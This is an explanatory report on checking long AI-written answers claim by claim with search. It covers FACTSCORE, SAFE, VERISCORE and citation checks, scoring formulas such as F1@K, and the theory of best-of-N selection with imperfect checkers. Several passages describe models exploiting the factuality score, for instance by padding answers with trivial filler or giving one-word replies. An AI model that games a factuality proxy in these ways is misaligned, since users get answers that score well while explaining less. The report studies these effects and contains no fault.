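# Checking open-ended AI answers claim by claim with search: methods, evidence and limits

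## Why long answers are hard to check, and the idea of checking them claim by claim

Claim-by-claim checking is a method for judging long texts written by AI language models. A program splits a text into single factual statements, looks for evidence on each one in search results or a set of documents, and labels each statement supported or not supported. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to short biographies written by models, measuring what share of the statements Wikipedia supported. Other researchers use the labels to correct an answer, or to pick the best supported of several, before the user sees anything. Both are ways of spending extra computing time on an answer, which helps most reliably on problems where a computer can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Claim-by-claim checking is an attempt to make that possible for at least part of an answer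 that a computer can't otherwise check, such as an account of a historical event.

### Spending more computation on an answer

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and users often take the first answer. Developers can instead use more computation when the model answers, without retraining it. This is inference-time computing (inference is the stage at which a trained model answers requests), which many papers call test-time scaling. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates three ways of doing it. The model can keep working on one answer, reasoning for longer or revising what it has. It can write many complete answers, and a rule or a program then picks one or combines them. Or it can search by trying several openings, scoring the unfinished attempts and continuing only the promising ones. Many systems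 mix the three.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) identifies two quantities that determine whether sampling many answers is useful. Coverage is the fraction of problems for which at least one sample is right. Precision is how often one can pick out the right sample from the others. More samples raise coverage, but a person or a program still has to pick out the right one.

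Computer code can be checked with unit tests, small programs that run the code and compare what it does with what it should do. Brown and colleagues had a model attempt each of a set of real software faults up to 250 times, and used each project's own tests to identify the attempts that worked. The share of faults fixed rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56%. They had no such tests for mathematical word problems, so they picked answers by majority vote or with models trained to score them. As the number of samples from a small model rose from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the samples rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. Over the same range, the selection method that improved most went from picking the correct answer for 40.50% of problems to 41.41%.

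A formal proof checker is the extreme case of a good checker. In the programming language Lean, a computer verifies every step of a mathematical argument. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was roughly 17 million lines of code with no explanatory paper. Two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). No one reads that much code in a day, but the computer check made reading it unnecessary.

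### Why a report has no such checker

*Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing test problems for AI systems, calls a task verifiable only if a program is almost certain to catch errors and to accept correct solutions. It advises designers to reject tasks that need subjective grading. "Explain why the first Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed" does not meet this standard because it is an open-ended task, meaning that no fixed key or test can mark an answer right or wrong. One good answer might be two paragraphs on aerodynamics, while another might be ten pages that also cover the bridge's budget and its designers. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *DRBench Pro* that such questions have many valid answers, and that a single reference answer rarely contains all the relevant knowledge.

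Long answers are also hard to check because of the work involved. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and a moment to check, but Wei notes in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier’s Law* that checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. A long report lacks three of the properties that Wei says make a task easy to verify: general agreement on what a good solution is, a check that takes seconds, and a verdict that closely tracks quality.

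Developers who still want to spend computation on such tasks rely on a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for the quality they want. The usual proxy is a grade from a judge model, a language model that reads the whole answer. Hariri and colleagues caution that the grade's usefulness depends on how developers trained the judge and how they use it, and they cite earlier work in which judges favoured longer answers, or answers in a certain position. Xu, Zhang and colleagues warn in *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) that their system, which has to judge correctness, coverage, relevance and style for itself, can leave the user with a worse answer than the original if it judges wrongly.

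A single grade also doesn't show which parts of an answer are wrong. Min and colleagues counted more than four pieces of information per sentence in the biographies ChatGPT wrote for them in 2023, and in 40% of the sentences some pieces were supported and others were not. Even a sentence is often too large for one verdict, and smaller pieces are easier to check. In *Best-of-Evidence*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) use the term "partial verification" for cases where there is no reliable verdict on a whole response but someone could check a single finding in it. They work on questions about medical images, but the description fits written reports just as well.

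### One answer, split by hand

Suppose that a user asks why the first Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed, and a model gives this (invented) answer:

> The first Tacoma Narrows Bridge fell into Puget Sound on 7 November 1940, four months after it opened. Solid steel girders ran along both sides of its deck and caught the wind. The wind that morning blew at 120 miles per hour. The bridge stood in Washington State, whose capital is Olympia. Its fall is the most gripping failure in the history of engineering, and every student should watch the film of it.

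A claim is a single factual statement, small enough for a reader to judge true or false on its own. Splitting the five sentences as finely as seems sensible gives nine candidates, two of which are not claims.

| Statement | Can one look it up? | Does it help to answer the question? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The first Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed on 7 November 1940. | Yes, and it is true | Yes, as background |
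| 2. The first Tacoma Narrows Bridge opened four months before it collapsed. | Yes, and it is true | Yes, as background |
| 3. Solid steel girders ran along both sides of the first Tacoma Narrows Bridge's deck. | Yes, and it is true | Yes, part of the cause |
| 4. The side girders of the first Tacoma Narrows Bridge caught the wind. | Yes, and it is true | Yes, part of the cause |
| 5. The wind at the first Tacoma Narrows Bridge blew at 120 miles per hour on the morning it collapsed. | Yes, and it is false: the speed was about 40 | It would, if it were right |
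| 6. The first Tacoma Narrows Bridge stood in Washington State. | Yes, and it is true | Hardly |
| 7. The capital of Washington State is Olympia. | Yes, and it is true | No |
| 8. The collapse is the most gripping failure in the history of engineering. | No, this is an opinion | No |
| 9. Every student should watch the film of the collapse. | No, this is advice | No |

Each row replaces "it" or "its" in the answer with the bridge's full name. Whoever checks the claim may not see the rest of the answer, and a search for "it opened four months earlier" would find nothing useful. Researchers call this rewriting decontextualisation.

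Statements 8 and 9 are left out because no search could settle them. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) is a claim checker, which is software that extracts claims, fetches evidence and gives each claim a verdict. It is designed to extract only statements about a particular event or state of affairs, and to skip advice, opinion and fiction. Song, Kim and Iyyer had noticed an earlier checker extracting items such as "I am 1000% better". It is not always clear what to leave out, though. Statement 9 assumes that a film of the collapse exists, which one can look up, and another person splitting the same answer might well add that as a tenth row.

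The claim in row 7 is filler. It is true and easy to support, but it doesn't help the person who asked. Whether it counts in the answer's favour depends on the labels available. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses four labels (supported, irrelevant, unverifiable and non-factual), so the Olympia claim would be labelled irrelevant. A checker with only "supported" and "not supported" would give it the same credit as the claim about the girders.

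### True, supported and good

The word "true" appears in the table's middle column, but no claim checker can establish truth directly. A checker judges a claim only against the evidence it has retrieved, meaning passages or search snippets. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) turned this comparison into a test for human readers. A statement s is attributable to a passage P if an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to P, s". They deliberately do not call such a statement factual, since that would also require judging how good the source is.

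A checker can label a true claim unsupported or a false claim supported. If the search returns only pages about the replacement bridge, which opened under the same name in 1950, claim 3 gets the verdict "not supported" although it is true. A false claim can be labelled supported when a source is wrong. Some physics textbooks attribute the collapse to simple resonance, in which gusts of wind arrive in time with the bridge's natural swing, but engineers who studied it blame a twisting motion that drew its energy from a steady wind. A checker that retrieved one of those textbooks would label the resonance explanation supported. The judge instructions in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, guard against both mistakes by stating that a web address in a report does not prove factual support and that a lack of verified sources does not prove an assertion false.

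The field's terms blur the distinction between support and truth. *Thomson* (2026) uses "factuality" to mean the degree to which a report gives valid citations that entail its claims, which is a measure of support. Min and colleagues are more explicit that they ask whether a chosen source supports a statement, and leave aside whether the statement is true in some global sense.

An answer can be poor even when all its claims are supported. If the bridge answer said 40 miles per hour instead of 120, a search would support every claim in it that can be looked up. But the answer would still leave out the twisting, which is most of what the user wanted to know. If it were then cut to claims 1, 6 and 7, it would still pass the check but would explain nothing. These checks can find unsupported statements but, as Huang and colleagues put it, they cannot penalise what a report leaves out.

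An answer can also be false even when a source supports each of its claims. Chiang (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, showed that models sometimes combine verifiable facts about different people or things with the same name into a false paragraph. For example, a search would support both "the Tacoma Narrows Bridge opened in 1950" and "the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in 1940", because the claims are about two different bridges. Together, they describe a bridge that collapsed ten years before it opened. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, expects authors to attach a checklist to their documents covering accuracy, logical consistency, a novel central idea and readable writing. Claim checking tests accuracy and, at most, a little of the logical consistency.

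### Two uses for the verdicts

A draft is one complete candidate answer sampled from the model. After checking its claims, a system can send the draft back to the model for revision. In the bridge example, it would return claim 5 with the passage that gives the wind speed as about 40 miles per hour, and ask for a correction. The request has to identify which claim failed, and preferably explain why. Revision tends to fix what the checker flagged, so the missing explanation of the twisting would probably still be missing.

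The other use of claim verdicts is to choose between drafts. In best-of-N selection, a system samples N drafts, scores each one with a proxy and returns the one with the highest score. If the proxy comes from claim verdicts, a draft with the right wind speed should score higher than the one above. This needs only a score for each draft, so the model doesn't have to rewrite anything. But selection cannot return anything better than the best draft sampled, and *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) states that it helps only if the drafts differ in quality and the scorer can detect the difference. If all five drafts omit the twisting, for example, selection cannot improve the answer on that point, even with a perfect scorer.

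Xu and colleagues combine the two uses, but their criteria cover more than factual claims. Their verifier finds one weakness in a draft, guides a single repair, then scores both versions. The user gets the revision only if it outscores the original by a set margin, which gives some protection against repairs that make the answer worse.

### What kinds of evidence bear on the method

Under stated assumptions, researchers can use mathematical theory to work out how much revising answers or choosing among them could achieve with a checker of a given accuracy. The accuracy of real checkers has to be measured, so they have people label the same claims, ideally from the same evidence, and count how often the automatic verdicts agree with those labels. High agreement on single claims does not show that anyone ends up with a better answer.

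Controlled experiments address that by changing only one part of the process at a time, such as how a program splits the text, what evidence the search supplies, or whether the verdicts are used to revise an answer or to choose between answers. They can also show what happens when a system is pushed hard towards a high claim score, for instance whether its answers fill up with trivial facts like the capital of Washington State. Cost measurements show how much any gain costs and when further checks are no longer worth the expense.

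Studies of overall quality ask experts or users to judge whole answers, then test whether the better answers also have better claim scores. Audits of released products examine the answers people receive, including how often the cited pages support the text. An audit can show that a fault reaches the public, but an outsider can seldom tell whether it arose in splitting the answer into claims, searching for evidence or judging the claims.

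## How a claim checker turns an answer into a score

Most of the claim checkers used in 2025 and 2026 derive from three systems. FACTSCORE, released in 2023, checks biographies against Wikipedia. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), released by Jerry Wei and colleagues in 2024, uses Google searches so that it can handle other topics. VERISCORE, also from 2024, kept the Google searches but changed which statements the software extracts. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) traces the now dominant procedure to these three. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, October 2026) still used VERISCORE to compare five ways of training models to make fewer factual errors.

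The three systems go through much the same steps, but they carry them out differently and sometimes skip one.

| Step | FACTSCORE | SAFE | VERISCORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Everything in a sentence, without its context | Nearly the same prompt as FACTSCORE | Only verifiable claims, with nearby sentences in view |
| Decontextualisation | None | One extra model call per claim | Part of extraction |
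| Filter | None in the automatic version | Drops claims irrelevant to the question | Skips opinion, advice, fiction and the like |
| Search query | None | A model writes one, five times per claim | The claim itself |
| Evidence | Five passages from the subject's Wikipedia page | Google results | Up to ten Google results |
| Verdict | True or false | Supported or not supported | Supported or unsupported |
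| Score | Factual precision | F1@K | F1@K |

### Extracting the claims

FACTSCORE cuts an answer into sentences and sends each one to a language model with the instruction "Please breakdown the following sentence into independent facts". In one of the prompt's eight worked examples, the sentence "He was an American composer, conductor, and musical director" becomes four facts, one for the nationality and one for each job.

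The examples in the FACTSCORE prompt teach the model to split sentences finely, and sometimes to repeat itself. One sentence about a man named Bateman yields the claims that he has written two short films, that he has directed two short films, and that he has written and directed two short films. If the answer is wrong about the films, one mistake produces three unsupported claims. SAFE uses almost the same prompt, and Song and colleagues found the same overlap in its output. For example, it produced separate claims that Longwood House is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world.

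VERISCORE's prompt tells the model to write each claim as a single event or state, with the time and place needed to identify it. This gives fewer, longer claims. Magomere and colleagues ran the FACTSCORE and VERISCORE prompts with the same small model on the same six sets of texts, and got averages of 22.9 and 8.3 claims per text, respectively. Because the score is a share of all claims, the choice of prompt can change it before any evidence is checked. The extracted claims also vary when the prompt is fixed. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same answers twice with VERISCORE, the two lists of claims were identical for fewer than half of the answers.

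Some statements lose their meaning when a model splits them. Song and colleagues give the example of a claim that winning a 1968 karate championship solidified Chuck Norris's reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A checker can look up both the championship and the reputation, but finding both doesn't show that one led to the other. Causal explanations, like the one the user wanted about the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, are full of such links. Magomere and colleagues try to preserve them by having the model name the relationship (such as cause, sequence, comparison or attribution) before it splits the sentence.

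### Making each claim stand alone

FACTSCORE has no decontextualisation step. The model sees one sentence at a time, so many of its claims begin with "He". This does little harm when the checker searches only the page about that man, but it causes problems when a claim refers to something else. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", which no one can check without knowing which film it means.

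SAFE searches the whole web, so each claim needs to name the person or thing it is about. It sends every claim back to the model to have vague references replaced with names. VERISCORE avoids this extra call by having the model write self-contained claims as it splits each sentence. The model sees the user's question, up to three sentences before the one it is splitting, and one sentence after it. Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *FactBench* that such a narrow window can miss context from much earlier in a long answer. If page one of a report introduces the replacement bridge of 1950 and page four mentions "the new bridge", the nearby sentences may not show which bridge is meant. Their checker, VERIFY, uses the full answer and rewrites the claims in a separate step.

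Even a full name may not be enough to identify a person. In the VERISCORE study, Song and colleagues checked the claim that Jessica Barboza was born in São Paulo. The search returned a woman born in Maracaibo, a style blogger, and a Facebook user from São Paulo, and the three people asked to judge the claim disagreed on the verdict. Magomere and colleagues' prompt allows the model to report that it cannot decontextualise a sentence, which is probably better than guessing the missing name.

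### Deciding which claims to check

A checker may drop a claim because nobody could verify it or because it has nothing to do with the question. VERISCORE filters only for verifiability, while it extracts claims. VERIFY makes the filter a separate decision. The model labels each piece of the answer as a fact, claim, instruction, disclaimer, question or something else, and the software checks only the facts and claims.

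SAFE has a relevance check instead. A model decides whether each claim helps to answer the question, and the software discards those that don't. Song and colleagues tested this on five texts containing 211 claims. They found that SAFE discarded 11% of the claims, and that 58% of those discarded were relevant. One was the construction date of Castello Maniace in Sicily, from a reply to someone who had asked for examples of beautiful castles. The sample is small, at about 23 discarded claims, but Zhao and colleagues also left the check out of their system, BAFE, because they had seen no completely irrelevant statements in the answers they examined.

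Amatya and colleagues added a relevance filter to VERISCORE. Among models that wrote long answers, precision fell by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on a set of general factual requests, which suggests that precision is overstated without such a filter. Their filter also rejected many claims that human readers thought relevant, so they treat these drops as upper bounds.

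An irrelevant claim affects the score differently depending on the method. In the human-labelled version of FACTSCORE, annotators could mark a claim irrelevant, which kept it in the total but did not count it as supported. Marking the claim that Olympia is the capital of Washington State as irrelevant would therefore lower the bridge answer's score. SAFE would remove the claim from the calculation if its relevance check worked as intended. VERISCORE would extract the claim and find support for it, which would raise the answer's precision.

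### Finding evidence

Min and colleagues designed FACTSCORE to check facts against the Wikipedia page about the person, so it needs no search query. Its retriever, a program that ranks passages by how well they match a text, picks the five best passages from that page. This method can mark a correct fact as unsupported if the fact appears only on another page. For example, an actor's page needn't say who directed each of his films, and Zhao and colleagues found a correct statement about the director of *The Devil's Advocate* marked as unsupported in a biography of Lanny Flaherty.

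For each claim, SAFE runs five rounds of search by default. In each round, a language model writes a query and SAFE runs it on Google. Zhao and colleagues noticed that many of the results were duplicates. BAFE checks claims against Wikipedia first, then runs one Google query for each claim that fails there. VERIFY also runs five rounds, but in each new round the model judges how relevant the results so far are and adjusts the query.

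VERISCORE uses the claim, unchanged, as a Google query and collects the title, link and snippet (the short extract that Google shows) of up to ten results. It doesn't open the pages, so it can miss evidence that the snippets leave out. For the claim "Google Angular supports dependency injection", no snippet mentioned that Google maintains Angular, a toolkit for building web applications, but a notice at the bottom of one of the pages did. Searching for a false claim may also favour pages that repeat the error, such as the wrong figure of 120 miles per hour for the wind at the Tacoma Narrows.

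*FactReasoner* (2025) also uses the claim as the query, but notes that a query written by a model would probably find better evidence. Its main change is that it can compare each claim with everything found for the whole answer, not just the results of that claim's own search, since a passage found for one claim often settles another. In a test on biographies with Wikipedia evidence, this raised the average number of supported claims from 13 to 19 per biography, and the verdicts came closer to human labels.

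### Giving a verdict

FACTSCORE shows a language model the five passages and the claim, followed by "True or False?". If the software has access to the probabilities the model assigns to the two words, it takes the more probable one. Otherwise, it reads the model's reply. VERISCORE's prompt is longer and includes about nine judged examples. It tells the model to answer "supported" only if the search results support everything in the claim and contradict none of it, so one wrong date fails an otherwise correct claim. It also tells the model to consider whether each link leads to a trustworthy source.

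A model's prior associations can override the evidence. Min and colleagues' checker accepted the false claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name, although a passage described him as a Canadian architect. Careful people would also disagree about some claims. For example, the title of Gerhard Fischer's Wikipedia page calls him an inventor, but he commercialised the metal detector, which Alexander Graham Bell had invented decades earlier. Min and colleagues assume that nobody could dispute whether a source supports a claim, and they chose biographies partly because this assumption mostly holds for them.

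The label "unsupported" can mean that the search results contradict a claim, conflict with one another, or contain too little to decide. Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against VERISCORE's search results. The results supported 176 claims, contradicted 9, conflicted with one another on 7, and contained too little to decide the other 128. Because contradictions were so rare, Song and colleagues merged all the claims that were not supported into one label, and 89% of the claims under that label were ones for which the search had found too little. A user who reads "unsupported" as "false" would usually be going beyond the evidence.

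VERIFY and *FactReasoner* use a third label for undecided claims. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues score an undecidable claim as half as bad as an unsupported one, a weight they chose after inspecting examples by hand. The distinction is more useful in a system that revises drafts than in one that only produces a score, because a contradicted claim needs correcting, while an undecided one may only need another search.

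### Adding up the verdicts

The simplest score is factual precision. If an answer has T claims and the checker supports S of them, then

P = S / T

Each claim counts the same, an assumption that *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the 2023 system, keeps.

The software also needs a rule for answers without any claims. FACTSCORE ignores answers in which the model declines to respond, which can inflate the score of a model that declines whenever it is unsure. Amatya and colleagues gave answers with no claims a precision of zero. One of their models had learned to reply in a word or a single sentence, and VERISCORE usually extracted no claims from its replies. That model's average precision on the set of general requests was 0.101 under this rule, and 0.781 when they left out the answers with no claims.

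Precision alone favours saying little: the bridge answer cut down to three supported claims would score 1.0. The usual remedy is to combine precision with recall, which normally means the share of all the right items that someone found. Nobody has a list of everything that a good answer about the bridge should contain, so Jerry Wei and colleagues replaced the list with a number, K, the count of supported claims expected in a full answer. Recall at K is

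R@K = S / K, or 1 if S is greater than K

F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays low if either number is low:

F1@K = 2 × P × R@K / (P + R@K), or 0 if S = 0

Suppose a system has sampled two drafts. Draft A is short and careful, with 10 claims, of which the checker supports 9. Draft B is longer and has 30 claims, 24 of them supported. With K = 20 the scores are:

| | Draft A | Draft B |
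|---|---|---|
| Claims (T) | 10 | 30 |
| Supported claims (S) | 9 | 24 |
| Precision | 9/10 = 0.90 | 24/30 = 0.80 |
| Recall at 20 | 9/20 = 0.45 | 1 (24 is more than 20) |
| F1@20 | 0.60 | 0.89 |

Best-of-N selection by precision would return draft A, and selection by F1@20 would return draft B. Draft B has 15 more claims that the checker could support, but it also has six that the checker couldn't, compared with one in draft A. Which draft is better depends on what the user wants the answer for, which neither formula includes.

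As long as a draft has no more than K supported claims, F1@K simplifies to 2S / (T + K). Adding a claim then raises the expected score if the chance that the checker supports it is greater than half the current score. Draft A scores 0.60, so any claim with more than a 30% chance would help. A guess with a 40% chance would slightly raise draft A's expected F1@20 but lower its expected precision. Once a draft has K supported claims, recall stops growing, and another claim helps only if it is more likely to be supported than the draft's average claim.

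### How researchers choose K

In the example, draft B wins with K = 20. If we keep the same drafts and verdicts and set K = 10, draft B still scores 0.89, but draft A scores 0.90 and wins narrowly. With K = 40, draft B wins by 0.69 to 0.36.

According to *HalluLens* (2025), which gives results for K = 64 and K = 178, Jerry Wei and colleagues based K on the answer lengths people prefer. GPT-4 Turbo scored highest at both values, with 95.0 out of 100 at K = 64 and 66.4 at K = 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models tested, 92.8, but an F1@64 of only 73.5. *FactAlign* (2024) follows SAFE's procedure but sets K at 100.

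Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they are comparing on one kind of question, so they don't have to guess what people want. This gave them 32 for a set of questions about specific topics, 26 for biographies and 11 for ordinary chatbot requests. The drawback is that an answer's score depends on which other models are in the comparison. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the group of models moved F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers, which is bigger than most of the differences between the training methods they were testing. They fixed K at 20 for biographies and 19 for general requests.

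Setting K to the median number of claims also rewards wordiness if most of the models are wordy. Song and colleagues found this with short factual questions, where K was 4. The checker found support for 74.7% of GPT-4o's claims and 72.7% of Claude 3 Haiku's, but GPT-4o scored 58.2 with an average of 3.4 claims per answer, while Claude 3 Haiku scored 77.9 with 5.5. The extra claims were mostly background that the questions hadn't asked for.

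*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) rejects the median because it is a poor guide to how many claims a complete answer could contain, and instead reports the number of supported claims alongside precision. The paper also states that recall can exceed 1, but Song and colleagues' formula doesn't allow that. Reporting two numbers is more informative for a reader comparing models, but a program that has to return one draft needs a rule for weighing detail against errors, and F1@K is at least an explicit one. Using a single K for a whole set of questions seems harder to defend, because "Who designed the bridge?" and "Why did the bridge collapse?" need answers of very different lengths.

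### Checking claims against the sources an answer cites

Many AI products now search the web and write reports with citations. A checker can open the cited pages instead of running its own search. It then tests whether each cited page supports the sentence that cites it, rather than whether the claim has support anywhere a search can reach.

The judge instructions in *CompareDR* require separate verdicts on whether the cited pages support a claim and whether the claim is true. For the citation verdict, the judge model may use only the text of the pages that the report cited. For the verdict on the fact, it may use all the evidence collected, but extra sources cannot make a failed citation pass. If a report correctly gives the wind speed at the bridge as about 40 miles per hour but cites a page about toll prices, the fact passes and the citation fails. A report that blames simple resonance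 and cites a textbook that does the same gets the opposite verdicts. Someone deciding what to believe needs the verdict on the fact, while someone who plans to quote the report and its sources needs both.

A claim may also cite several pages. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) scores each pairing of a claim with a cited source separately, giving 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. It reports the average score and the share of pairs with full support. This is strict on claims that need two sources together. If a report says that the replacement bridge opened ten years after the first one fell, and cites one page for 1940 and another for 1950, neither page supports the whole claim, so both pairs score 0. The instructions in *CompareDR* let the judge combine sources but not supply missing premises itself.

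*DeepTRACE* (2025) uses two ratios. Citation accuracy is the share of a report's citations in which the cited page supports the statement. Citation thoroughness is the number of correct citations divided by the number the report could have made from its own sources. In the worked example, four of a report's seven citations are correct, so its accuracy is 4/7. It could have made ten correct citations from its sources, so its thoroughness is 4/10. A statement that has no citation and that none of the report's sources supports affects neither ratio, whereas a check against the open web would give it a verdict.

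Citation checks also have to handle dead links and paywalled pages. The *CompareDR* instructions tell the judge not to treat a page it couldn't retrieve as evidence against the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) separately measures whether a link works, whether the page is relevant, and whether it supports the claim. Across 14 models, the links generally worked and led to relevant pages, but the models scored lowest on support for the claim. Min and colleagues found an early sign of this in 2023 in biographies by the search-based product PerplexityAI, which attached citations to 36.0% of the sentences that Wikipedia supported and 37.6% of those that it didn't.

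## Theory: what imperfect checks can and cannot deliver

Checkers make mistakes, and a system may not have time to check every claim in a long answer. Probability theory can show how useful verdicts are when some are wrong or missing. The results below rely on simplifying assumptions, and their numbers hold only when those assumptions do.

### Wrong verdicts shrink the differences between drafts

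Suppose that a checker accepts a share a of the true claims in a draft and a share f of the false ones. If P is the draft's true precision, the share of its claims that really are true, then on average the checker will measure

aP + f(1 − P) = f + (a − f)P

Statisticians have long used this equation for imperfect tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to LLM judges. With a = 0.9 and f = 0.2, a draft with no false claims scores 0.9 on average and a draft with no true claims scores 0.2. The average difference in score between any two drafts is therefore 70% of the actual difference in their shares of true claims.

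If two drafts have 30 claims each, 27 of them true in one and 24 in the other, their true precisions are 0.90 and 0.80, but their expected scores are 0.83 and 0.76. Actual scores vary around these averages because chance affects each verdict. If the errors are independent, the better draft scores higher about 74% of the time and ties about 11% of the time, so it wins about 80% of the time when a coin toss settles ties. A weaker checker, with a = 0.8 and f = 0.4, would narrow the expected gap to 0.04, and the better draft would win less than two-thirds of the time.

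Longer drafts make the choice easier, since chance errors tend to cancel out. If both drafts had 120 claims and the same precisions as before, the first checker would pick the better one about 19 times in 20.

Anyone who knows a and f can run the formula backwards:

P = (measured precision − f) / (a − f)

This correction turns 0.83 back into 0.90. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for scores from judge models, using a set of human labels to estimate the two error rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when a − f is small. If a − f were 0.1, an error of 0.03 in the measured precision would become an error of 0.30 in the estimate. The correction helps estimate a model's precision over many answers, but it can't help choose between drafts because it leaves their order unchanged.

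All of this assumes that a and f are the same for every draft. If the worse draft's false claims are unusually plausible and the checker accepts 60% of them, that draft's expected score is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.84, slightly above the better draft's 0.83. Longer drafts would then make the wrong choice more likely.

### How much best-of-N selection can gain

The comparison of two drafts extends to best-of-N selection. Assume that, among drafts answering the same question, score and true quality are jointly normal: both follow bell curves, and quality rises with the score along a straight line with random scatter around it. The expected gain over taking a single draft at random is then

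gain = r × s × E(N)

Here r is the correlation between score and quality (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if the score is perfect), and s is the standard deviation of quality across drafts. E(N) is the expected maximum of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1).

M and Karmakar (2026) prove in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* that the winning draft's expected quality is r times the expected highest score, when score and quality are measured in standard deviations from their averages. In these units, each draft's quality is r times its score, plus a remainder that is independent of all the scores. The system selects by score alone, so the winner's remainder is zero on average, like any other draft's. *Sampling headroom is not selection gain* (Jiang, Lu and Gao, 2026) states the same result as a share of the gain that a perfect checker would deliver. That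 share is exactly r, whatever the number of drafts.

Suppose that quality means true precision, and that it varies between drafts with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the drafts have 30 claims each and average about 85% true, the checker with a = 0.9 and f = 0.2 has an r of about 0.5. The expected gains in true precision are:

| Drafts sampled (N) | E(N) | Gain with r = 0.5 | Gain with a perfect checker |
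|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.4 points | 2.8 points |
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.6 points | 5.1 points |
| 8 | 1.42 | 3.6 points | 7.1 points |
| 16 | 1.77 | 4.4 points | 8.8 points |

The gain flattens because each new draft is less likely to be the best so far. The second draft has a one in two chance of beating the first, while the sixteenth has a one in sixteen chance of beating the other fifteen, and when it does, the margin is usually small. For large N, E(N) grows roughly as the square root of 2 ln N. A better checker can therefore replace many extra drafts. With r = 0.5, a system needs about 32 drafts to match the gain from four drafts with a perfect checker.

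The relevant r is the correlation between judge scores and quality among drafts of the same question. A judge model can have a high correlation across a whole dataset just because it scores easy questions high and hard ones low. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* gives the example of four drafts with qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge ties all four, the system picks at random and gets an average quality of 0.74 instead of 0.90, even if the judge's correlation across the dataset is high.

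Users want an answer that is good overall, and true precision is only part of that. If true precision correlates at 0.4 with overall quality, and the claim score carries no other information about overall quality, then a claim score that correlates at 0.5 with true precision correlates at only 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 with overall quality. Selecting answers by that score would recover a fifth of the possible gain.

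The formula has had mixed success when its assumptions don't hold. Jiang and colleagues tested it on computer-generated videos, where the correlation between score and quality explained about 63% of the variation in the share of the possible gain that selection recovered. M and Karmakar found that the formula could overestimate or underestimate a checker's value. In an artificial programming task, a checker with a correlation of about 0.50 delivered only 0.32 of a perfect checker's value at N = 4,096. Judge models grading real code had a correlation of only about 0.12 but delivered 0.74 of the value at N = 32. Selection depends only on how the checker ranks drafts, and a judge can rank the best ones well even if its scores don't rise linearly with quality. When M and Karmakar estimated the correlation from ranks, their predictions for the judge models had a median error of about 4%.

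### Why selection amplifies a checker's bias

The proof holds for any trait that is jointly normal with the score, including an unwanted one. Suppose that a checker's scores correlate at 0.3 with the amount of filler in a draft, perhaps because trivial facts are easy to find in a search. With two drafts, the highest-scoring draft has on average 0.17 standard deviations more filler than a typical draft, and with 16 drafts it has 0.53 more. Running the checker several times and averaging its verdicts would remove some of the random errors and raise r, but the bias would remain because every run shares it.

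Factual precision is biased in this way towards short drafts. Suppose each claim independently has an 83% chance of a "supported" verdict. A draft with three claims then has a 57% chance of scoring a perfect 1.0, while a draft with 30 claims has a chance of about 0.4%. If even a few drafts are very short, selection by precision will probably return one of them. F1@K reduces this bias.

More drafts can even make the result worse. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, point out that at N = 64 about half of the winners come from the top 1% of the checker's scores, a region that ordinary accuracy figures hardly reflect. They worked out what happens as N grows, depending on the kind of error the checker makes:

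- If the errors are normal and independent of quality, selection keeps improving towards the best possible draft.
- If the errors follow a Laplace distribution, in which large errors are more common, the gain levels off.
- If extreme errors are more common still, the highest scores come mostly from huge errors, and the result falls back towards that of a random draft.
- If the errors are normal but largest on bad drafts, the result can end up below that of a random draft.

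In Gui and colleagues' simulations of the last case, one checker failed in this way even though it ranked pairs of drafts correctly 83% of the time. They found few such failures in real sets of answers to mathematics, science and programming questions, and all of them were in programming. M and Karmakar deliberately produced one with a checker that judged short programs only by superficial features. The quality of the chosen program peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 by 2,048, while choosing by running the programs reached 0.83. The report later covers experiments in which claim scores themselves become the target.

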